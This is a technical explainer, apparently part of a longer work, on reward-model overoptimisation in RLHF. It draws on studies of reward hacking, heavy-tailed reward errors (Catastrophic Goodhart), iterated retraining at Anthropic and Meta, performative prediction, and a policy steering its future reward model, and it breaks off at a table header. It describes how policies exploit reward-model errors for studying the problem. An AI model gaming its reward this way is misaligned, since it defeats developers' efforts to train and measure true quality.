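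For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p_0(1-p_0)\,g$, where $p_0$ is the starting frequency and $g$ is the average difference in reward between answers with and without it. In the earlier example of rhymed poems, raters favoured the trait 55 to 45, which makes $g$ about 0.20. Suppose that 20 per cent of the reference policy's answers have the trait, instead of half. The covariance is then about 0.032, and with a penalty weight of 0.05, the first-order estimate is that the trait's frequency rises by 64 percentage points.

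That change is too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate. If the reward gap is the same for all kinds of answer, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of exactly $e^{g/\beta}$. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 13.8, so the trait appears in 93 per cent of answers. The table gives the result for several penalty weights.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Frequency, first-order estimate | Frequency, exact |
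|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 93% |

As with the poems, no rater has changed. The KL penalty does little to prevent the shift, because raising the frequency from 20 to 93 per cent requires a divergence of only about 1.3 nats, whereas OpenAI's final summarisation policies of 2020 had diverged by 14 to 18. If developers then take the trained policy as the new reference and repeat the step with the same reward model, the odds grow by the same factor again and the frequency passes 99.8 per cent.

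A trait can also spread because it covaries with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward. If raters care only about completeness, and complete answers happen to have more headings, headings will spread too. Traits that start out common also have an advantage over rare ones, even when the rare ones are better. With the same reward gap and penalty, a trait found in one answer in a thousand reaches only about 5 per cent, and a trait that the policy never produces cannot spread at all.

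The gold-model experiments could not have detected this kind of drift. If the gold model favours a trait 55 to 45, more of the trait raises the score, which is the experiments' measure of quality, so the curve keeps rising as the trait takes over. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

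The same derivation works for any quantity $f$ in place of the trait. If $f$ is the reward itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. If $f$ is true quality, it becomes the covariance between quality and reward, so the policy improves quickly only if the reward tracks quality and varies noticeably across the policy's answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the second condition in gradient-based training. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, but accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model could give three goldfish poems 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, in the right order, and the policy would learn very little from them, because each update depends on how far an answer's score lies from the average.

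Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if that model gives one good answer a much higher score than all others. Both theorems assume exact gradients, which no real system can compute. The second also assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so what it learns about one poem does not carry over to similar poems.

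Their experiments used ordinary training, with an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter policies against several substitute rewards, all adjusted to the same scale. One substitute ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. True reward rose much faster under another, which had a variance of 0.63 but correctly ranked only 66 per cent of pairs drawn from the policy's own outputs. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some substitutes raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.26.

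After one pass, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, although this is based on only a few reward models. Accuracy still mattered in the longer run, because the true reward of policies trained on inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner and could then start to fall. In best-of-n, where only the order of the scores counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

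Reward variance also depends on the policy. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. In tests with public reward models, the one that worked best for training differed from policy to policy. If a reward model scores tidy and untidy answers very differently but sound and unsound arguments almost the same, the policy will learn the easy proxy, tidiness, first, even when every ranking is correct.

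### How much harm a small error can do

Developers could avoid the problem if they found a proxy that was safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that this condition is extremely strict when the policy may assign any probabilities to its actions. Apart from constant rewards, only a proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward meets it.

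A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets a reward of 1 on both measures. A policy that gives the best answer 40 per cent of the time and the worst 60 per cent has an expected reward of 1.2 under the proxy but a true expected reward of 0.8. Expected reward weights each answer's score by its probability, so exaggerating one gap between scores can reverse the order of two policies.

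The result shows that harmful changes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist when the set of policies is finite. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. In Gao and colleagues' curves, any fall after the peak proves the proxy hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. By the *Correlated Proxies* definition, hacking begins only once the whole gain has been lost, which for best-of-n happens at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

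Low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best policy available. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one odd type of answer, which it scores one point too high, and that the reference policy writes such an answer once in a million times. The average error is a millionth of a point, and a test set of 10,000 pairs would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing any of these answers. But with a penalty weight of 0.05, the exact solution multiplies the odds of that type by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, if it is otherwise no better or worse than the rest. It then makes up 99.8 per cent of the policy's answers, so regret can be large. This example assumes that the policy reaches the optimum and that training comes across the odd answers, which it may never do at one in a million.

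Such a jump at least incurs a KL penalty, here about 14 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can be almost zero when the errors are heavy-tailed, that is, when the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error greater than $t$ is $1/t^2$. An error of more than a million then has a chance of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to its average reward, with a KL penalty of only about 0.00015 nats. It behaves like the original policy nearly all the time, so its true quality has hardly improved. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of reward with an arbitrarily small penalty.

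By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. For example, it fails if the reward model overrates long answers and length is related to quality.

To test whether a real reward model is heavy-tailed, the team scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, and hence light-tailed. They then searched for text with an extreme score. If the policy used the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, while its KL divergence from the original model would rise by more than 13 nats. These results are reassuring about the one reward model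 they searched in this way, but a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed errors. Developers can also prevent heavy tails by giving the reward an upper and a lower limit. Such limits would not stop the 55-to-45 trait from spreading, because that needs a reward gap of only 0.20.

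## Retraining the reward model on new comparisons

People can usually see when a policy has exploited its reward model, as with the abusive summary about gymnastics in 2020. Iterated RLHF relies on this. The policy finds the reward model's mistakes, and new comparisons of its outputs should correct them. Anthropic and Meta both built early chat models this way, and a later simulation helps explain why the method works.

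### Anthropic's weekly rounds

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers asked it for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, mostly using their own idea of what "helpful" meant.

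The team tested how far a policy could be trained against a reward model fitted only once. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on the first model and used the second only as a check. The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy's answers higher than the second did, so part of the reward was coming from quirks of the first model's half of the data. Larger reward models were more robust to this than small ones.

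This test needs no new labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that both models share. Bai and colleagues mention that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Both halves of the data came from the same workers, so both reward models could have learned to reward such links, and both scores would then have kept rising as the policy produced more of them.

The team blamed the disagreement at high scores on having too few comparisons of very good answers. To collect more, they used iterated RLHF, training each reward model on the old and new comparisons together and each policy from the original starting point. They ran a round roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. They already had 44,000 comparisons of answers from the original model and 52,000 of answers chosen by best-of-n, usually from 16 candidates. RLHF tends to make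 a policy's answers more alike, which would leave raters with less to compare, so the team offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

The final reward model, trained on all this data, predicted crowdworkers' choices 74 per cent of the time for the original model's answers, 70 per cent for the best-of-n answers and 67 per cent for answers from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues thought accuracy fell because better answers are harder to tell apart, and the Bradley-Terry formula supports this interpretation. Under the formula, a perfect reward model would predict 74 per cent of choices if the true scores in every pair differed by 1.05 points, and 67 per cent if they differed by 0.71 points. Answers about a third closer in quality would therefore explain the whole drop, without the reward model being stale or otherwise in error.

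Crowdworkers preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using the 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another using the same number drawn equally from all three sources, keeping everything else identical. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that comparisons of newer, better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of older answers.

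The benefit in that experiment may not have come mainly from the weekly retraining, because a third of the second policy's data came from best-of-n. The crowdworkers also changed over the project, and Bai and colleagues think their quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been better regardless of which answers the workers compared.

New comparisons keep a reward model up to date only for the situations they cover. Even the retrained reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the final policies, in large part because it had scored single answers at the end of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers judged live conversations that the policies had helped to write.

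The weekly rounds collected only helpfulness comparisons, so they could not fill a gap in the reward model's training on harmful requests. To collect data on those requests, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers and picked the more harmful of each pair, which made the conversations more harmful as they went on. The reward model therefore got little training on what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Early policies learned to give stock responses, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

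### Meta's fourteen batches

Meta repeated the process on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that raters supplied 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. As the data came in, Meta retrained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Meta's stated reason for retraining was that reward models lose accuracy as the chat model's outputs change, but the paper cites earlier work for this and does not measure the loss.

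The reward models' accuracy was still improving with more data at the end, but the raters' job was getting harder. They marked each preference as significant, clear, slight or negligible, and the share of negligible or unsure ratings rose sharply over the batches. The helpfulness reward model matched the raters' preference on 81 per cent of pairs with a significant difference but on only 55 per cent of near-ties, barely better than guessing. A growing share of each new batch therefore did little to improve the reward model.

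Meta attributes this to raters increasingly having to choose between two equally good answers. Two answers can also be hard to separate because they have the same fault. In the earlier example, an odd, overrated type of answer comes to make up 99.8 per cent of the policy's output. If raters compare two answers from that policy, only about 0.4 per cent of pairs, or four in a batch of 1,000, contain one odd answer and one normal one, which is too few to correct the score. If each pair instead sets an answer from the new policy against one from the old, nearly all 1,000 comparisons can help correct it.

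Meta's procedure avoided the worst of this problem because the two answers to each prompt came from different versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness. Meta also included its newest model and the previous one in the next round of rating, which gave it more varied answers and a direct comparison of the two models at no extra cost.

Old data also mattered for the policy. Meta trained the early versions by fine-tuning them on best-of-n answers, which at first came only from the previous version. The third version became worse at writing rhyming lines in poems, although it had improved overall. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. The raters and the reward model may have had nothing to do with the loss of rhyme, since a skill can fade when the latest training examples contain too little of it.

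Meta checked whether its reward models were drifting away from human preferences by comparing them with a more general reward model trained on public datasets. It found no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. That is plausible, but Meta reports no comparison run without the updates. Its reward models also gave Llama 2 a bigger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as the judge, although GPT-4 still put the final version's win rate above 60 per cent.

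Despite retraining, the answers shown to raters got longer, from an average of 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Meta was deliberately making the prompts more complex, which may explain the increase. But if raters also preferred longer answers, each new batch of comparisons would have trained that preference into the next reward model.

Meta kept the weekly cycle's basic plan for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model in each round on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches to train the policy with DPO. The reward model needs the old comparisons to retain what it learned from them, while the policy learns most from answers close to those it currently writes. Meta also dropped near-ties, where raters had found the two answers too similar.

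### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Commercial projects change the prompts, raters and training methods as they go, so it is hard to tell how much the new comparisons contribute. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated training under controlled conditions, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

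In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, always from the same starting network, and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Throughout training, they measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 instructions it had not been trained on.

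Repeating RLHF requires three decisions in each round: which comparisons to train the reward model on, which reward model to train the policy with, and which version of the policy to start from. Wolf and colleagues varied these decisions one at a time.

| Decision | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Only the newest; an equal sample from every round, with the total kept constant; all of them | Pooling all comparisons worked best |
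| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; a single model with averaged weights | Little difference between methods at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, average and lowest scores came close to pooling |
| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned policy; the last trained policy; a blend of the last policy and its own starting point | The original policy was the safest |

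With all comparisons pooled and the policy restarted each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when training moved the policy more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever comparisons the reward model had used. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every configuration.

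Part of this improvement could have come from having more data. A pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Their models were different, but Wolf and colleagues may have started in a range where any extra data would help.

A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000. Both had the same number of labels, so the improvement came from comparing the trained policy's own answers. This is the study's clearest evidence that new comparisons correct a stale reward model.

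Sampling equally from all rounds, again with the total held at 1,000 comparisons, did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. The clear advantage of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from having more comparisons and only a little from including old ones, and Wolf and colleagues also attribute it to the amount of data. Developers on a tight budget could get much of the benefit from a small, up-to-date dataset, but they would have no cheap substitute for the full collection.

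The averages don't show all of the remaining mismatch. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and spread, then compared their full distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy first fell as training brought the policy's answers closer to those in the reward model's data. It then rose at high KL divergence in every round, most steeply in the first. Retraining thus made the reward model reliable over a wider range of answers, but the policy could still move outside that range.

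### Where each new policy should start

In the simulation, continuing to train the previous round's policy was the worst option, although it would save computation and could build on what the policy had learned. Policies that had overoptimised in the early rounds failed to recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. When the researchers sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original policy each time, the results improved with every round.

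A better reward model can't easily fix such a policy because long optimisation makes its answers less varied. If the policy writes almost the same thing every time, the new reward model gives all its answers almost the same score, and training has little to reinforce. New comparisons are also less informative, since they pair texts that barely differ. The KL penalty doesn't correct the policy either, because in this setup it measures distance from the policy at the start of the latest round, so a policy that was already bad at that point incurs no penalty for staying the same.

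Blending is a compromise. The researchers set the starting weights for each round partway between the last policy's starting weights and its final weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $k$ for the round. If $\eta$ is 1, the policy continues from where it stopped, and if $\eta$ is 0, it returns to its previous starting point. Blended policies improved steadily on average and did better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues think blended policies might eventually match or overtake policies that restart each time. But the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover even with blending, so this approach also depends on stopping each round before overoptimisation becomes severe.

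Restarting the policy works because the comparisons and the reward model retain information from earlier rounds. The drawback is that each new policy has to relearn everything in one round, so that round's training limits how much it can improve. Anthropic restarted its policies in 2022. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes an experiment that also restarted its 7-billion-parameter policy and retrained the preference model on all past data in each of three rounds. The resulting policy beat others trained on a fixed set of comparisons, although a model again provided the labels.

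### What a constant judge leaves out

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from a simulation by Wolf and colleagues in which a fixed gold model acts as the judge. Changes in the policy could make the reward model stale and alter which pairs the gold model compared, but they could not alter how it judged them. The study therefore shows that new comparisons can repair a stale reward model, but it does not test what happens when raters change.

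With human raters, a narrowing gap would be harder to interpret. After several rounds of rhymed goldfish poems, raters might come to expect rhyme. A reward model retrained on their latest choices would then predict those choices just as well as if the raters had kept their old standards and the policy had learned to write better poems. Retraining keeps the reward model close to the raters' current preferences, so developers need another way to check whether those preferences have changed.

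In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers' preferences between models were less pronounced than in an earlier experiment by the company. Bai and colleagues thought the main reason was a change in how the models generated text. They also suggested that the group of workers might have changed, or that workers might have come to expect more after using better models. The data cannot separate these explanations.

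A constant judge can also be biased. When the judge is a gold model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, any bias it has counts as quality, and a more faithful proxy passes that bias on to the policy more efficiently. Repeated rounds of retraining may also fail to converge, even with a constant judge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, which violates one of the conditions for guaranteed convergence.

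### Updating without new labels

Lambert estimates that human data costs $1 to $10 per comparison, so Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $1.4 million to $14 million. That gives developers a reason to look for ways to update the reward model with the labels they already have.

One idea from statistics is to reweight the old comparisons. When the reward model is retrained, each old pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the old policy was:

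$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Weighting gives the most influence to old pairs that resemble the new policy's answers, so a reward model too small to fit all the data well still fits the relevant part. But weighting can't supply missing examples. If the new policy is 5 nats from the old one, an answer typical of the new policy turns up roughly once in 150 old answers, and a pair of them once in about 22,000 old pairs. OpenAI's final summarisation policies of 2020 had moved about three times as far. At such distances, a handful of pairs would get nearly all the weight, and the estimate would be very noisy. Capping the weights reduces the noise but gives up part of the correction.

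*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generates new comparisons without human raters. The method first trains the policy with DPO on its own answers, as ranked by the current reward model. It then pairs an answer from the policy before this update with one from the policy after it, and assumes that the newer answer is better. It trains the next reward model on these assumed preferences.

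The assumption will sometimes be wrong, so the method includes two safeguards. From each round of policy training, it keeps the version whose answers most often beat the previous policy's answers according to the reward model, and it stops if no version improves enough. It also discards a pair if the reward model scores the newer answer below the older one by at least one standard deviation of the older answers' scores. It keeps pairs in which the newer answer scores only slightly lower, because Shi and colleagues found that they help stop the reward model from fitting the new policy too closely.

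The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and a reward model of the same size. One pass through the data updated the policy, then the reward model, then the policy again. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23 to 54 per cent. Three rounds of DPO on the policy's own answers, without this way of updating the reward model, reached 47 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of technical questions, the win rate rose from 21 to 38 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for repeated DPO. The updated reward model performed about as well as GPT-4o on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

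These substantial gains suggest that updating the reward model helped, but some of the improvement on Arena-Hard may be due to length. The policy's answers there became about 17 per cent longer, while those from repeated DPO became slightly shorter, and the reported win rates are not adjusted for length.

The larger problem is that the process adds no new information about human preferences. Suppose the first reward model scores cheerful endings too highly. The updated policy writes more of them, the method marks its answers as better, and the next reward model learns to score cheerful endings even higher. The filter is unlikely to catch this, because it relies on the reward model that made the mistake, and a cheerful ending makes the newer answer less likely to score far below the older one. GPT-4's verdicts suggest that the newer answers were better on the whole in this experiment. But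 the reported results include only one update of the reward model, and such an error would need several to build up.

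## When retraining reinforces the reward model's errors

In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, new comparisons brought the reward model closer to the gold model. In theory, though, retraining can make a policy worse even if every new label is correct, because an error that steers the policy away from good answers also keeps the evidence against that error out of the next round's comparisons.

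### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, so the paper analyzes where repeated retraining leads.

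Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that result from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the model's loss, a measure of its error. A model can then be "best" in two ways:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if it has the lowest loss of any candidate on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

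Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin that responds to predictions about it. Each toss comes with a label $X$, which is either 1 or −1. The model assigns heads a probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the coin responds. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

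Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. Retraining moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.24 and 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. There the model predicts 75 per cent heads when $X$ is 1, which matches the coin's actual rate, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The error would be lower at $\theta = 1/3$, about 0.183, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. But at $\theta = 1/3$ the model predicts 83 per cent heads when $X$ is 1 and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time, so retraining would move $\theta$ away from that value.

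*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a later overview, compares stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point give no reason to doubt the model, even though a better one may exist.

Reward models predict raters' choices and also influence which answers raters get to compare. Once all the poems raters see about goldfish rhyme, for example, a reward model that undervalues unrhymed poems may still predict their choices very well. Retraining on those choices then leaves the error in place, even if raters would have preferred the best unrhymed poems.

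The harm this does depends on how strongly the model affects the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the effect is weak enough and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Under similar conditions, the stable point is also close to the optimal one. If the data change abruptly in response to the model, there may be no stable point. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least a half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

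*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) warns that stable points may be poor substitutes for optimal ones when nobody can bound the strength of the response in advance. In RLHF the response can be strong. With the penalty weight of 0.05 used in earlier examples, scoring a trait 0.1 points higher multiplies its odds by about 7.4. Newer work, such as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds stable points with far fewer rounds of deployment and without assuming that the data respond smoothly, but finding these points sooner does not make them better.

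### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) points out that if the data are a best response to the model, the stable point is a Nash equilibrium and the optimal point is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does the best it can given the other's move. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and takes into account how a follower will respond.

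Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, apply the Stackelberg game to repeated training. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower, and it responds with $\phi^*(\theta)$, the best fit to the labels on the policy's answers. If $J$ is the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, the leader's objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

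$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which gives the effect of changing the policy while the reward model stays fixed. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, gives the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model and, through it, on future reward.

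Ordinary training omits the second term because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. Developers retrain the reward model later, in a separate job that the optimisation algorithm has no information about. Calculating the term exactly would also require raters' verdicts on answers they haven't yet judged.

The missing factor $d\phi^*/d\theta$ comes from the fact that the gradient of the reward model's loss $L$ is zero at the best fit. It has to stay zero as the policy changes, and differentiating that condition gives

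$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\,H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how the loss curves around the best fit. Putting this into the chain rule produces an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward. If the reward model learns by squared error to match a true score $U$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\;\bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi r(x,y)$$

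where $\bar g$ is the gradient, with respect to $\phi$, of the average score of the policy's answers. If the reward model overrates an answer, training on that answer will lower its score and usually the scores of similar answers, so the correction counts against it. If the reward model underrates an answer, the correction usually counts in its favour. Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary training to reach the outcome that this corrected reward would lead to.

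The leader's best outcome is clearly also good for the raters in one case, when raters give every answer an absolute score and the reward model can add any constant to all its scores. The best squared-error fit then has an average error of zero on the policy's answers, so average reward equals average true quality. A policy trained as leader would therefore maximise true quality minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model misjudged individual answers.

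Comparisons offer no such guarantee, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A policy might then gain by writing some answers whose labels raise the scores of its other answers, and the steering term would reward that. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that higher reward need not mean higher true utility when the reward model is imperfect. They argue that a policy trained as leader will mostly stay where the reward model is reliable, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

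The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Otherwise, there may be several best fits, or the Hessian may have no inverse, and the policy's effect on the next reward model is no longer well defined. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. The team checked 81 points during one of their simulations, and the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at every point.

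The correction calculated with the inverse Hessian pointed in nearly the same direction as a version that leaves the Hessian out to save computation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports using the simpler version to approximate the formula, but the formula itself has no guarantee where its main assumption fails.

### How correct labels can push a policy too far

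Gauthier and colleagues prove that, in one simple case, ordinary retraining ends at the wrong answer. Each answer is a point in space, and its true utility depends on its distance from a target. The reward model is linear, so its score rises steadily in one direction without limit. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the origin replaces the KL penalty. In each round, the policy moves to the best point under the current reward model, and retraining then moves the model's score for that point towards the true utility.

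Some numbers show how this works. In one of the team's simulations, the highest possible utility is 10 and the target lies 3.46 units from the origin. Suppose that the reward model starts out pointing exactly at the target and that the policy begins close to the origin. Its path outwards then looks like this:

| Policy's distance from the origin | True utility | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
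| 2.00 | 5.26 | 0.80 |
| 3.46 (the target) | 10.00 | 2.40 |
| 4.00 | 9.17 | 3.20 |
| 4.50 | 7.25 | 4.05 |
| 4.99 | 4.98 | 4.98 |

At the target, the policy's answer is the best possible, but the reward model scores it at 2.4 instead of 10. Retraining correctly raises that score, but a linear model can do so only by becoming steeper. This increases the reward for going beyond the target, so the policy moves past it. At a distance of 4, the true utility has started to fall but is still far above the reward model's score, so retraining makes the model steeper again.

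The process stops at 4.99, where the policy has lost half of the possible utility. The reward model now gives the policy's answer exactly the right score, so retraining changes nothing. The reward model would wrongly score the target at about 3.5, but no new label will correct this error because the policy has moved away from the target.

A policy trained as the leader would stop at a distance of about 3.35, with a utility of 9.96. The reward model would become accurate wherever the policy settled, so the policy would gain nothing from choosing a point that scores well only under the current reward model. The steering term therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss in this example.

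### The ten-dimensional simulation

Real reward models are neural networks, which can represent a peak at least roughly. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in ten dimensions, with a small network of two 32-unit layers as the reward model. True utility was again a single peak of height 10. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and produced five new samples, and the reward model trained on the latest 50 samples.

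The ordinary policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. The policy with the correction settled close to it, and the result held on average over five random seeds. The correction in this simulation was a simplified one:

$$\tilde r = r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2 = (1-k)\,r + k\,U, \qquad k = \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Rearranging the formula, as on the right, shows that the corrected policy trains on a mixture of the reward model's score and the true utility, which makes the result hard to interpret. In the team's simulation with a linear reward model, $k$ is 1.2 at the target, so the true utility has a weight above 1 there and the reward model's score has a small negative weight. Better results are unsurprising when the reward includes the quantity that developers want but can't measure. The simulation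 is good evidence that ordinary training can fail, but weaker evidence that accounting for retraining is what fixes the problem.

The team also varied the reward model and its data while keeping the policy's training ordinary. Enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, so collapse was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true utility, as in the linear example. Keeping every sample also let the ordinary policy approach the peak, even with the small network, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help.

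These results qualify the paper's main claim, that dropping the steering term causes the collapse. Ordinary training dropped the term in all of these runs, yet did well in some. Dropping it does harm when the reward model is also too small or forgets too much.

### What the language-model test measured

The team then tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the model generated eight short answers to one prompt. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest reward and made it more probable. Two other versions added a correction to the reward before selecting an answer.

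The simulated rater was a frozen copy of the original Llama model. It compared the selected answer with one it had generated and favoured the one to which it assigned a higher probability per token. "True utility" in this test therefore effectively meant text that the original model was likely to generate.

One correction used the simulated rater's judgements of all eight candidates. The other, called lookahead, used the reward model's latest update to estimate which answers the model was overrating. If the update had reduced an answer's lead over the comparison answer, the method treated that lead as too large. Its estimate had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time.

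After training, each policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the policies' answers. The table combines the results for factual and adversarial questions.

| Correction, compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
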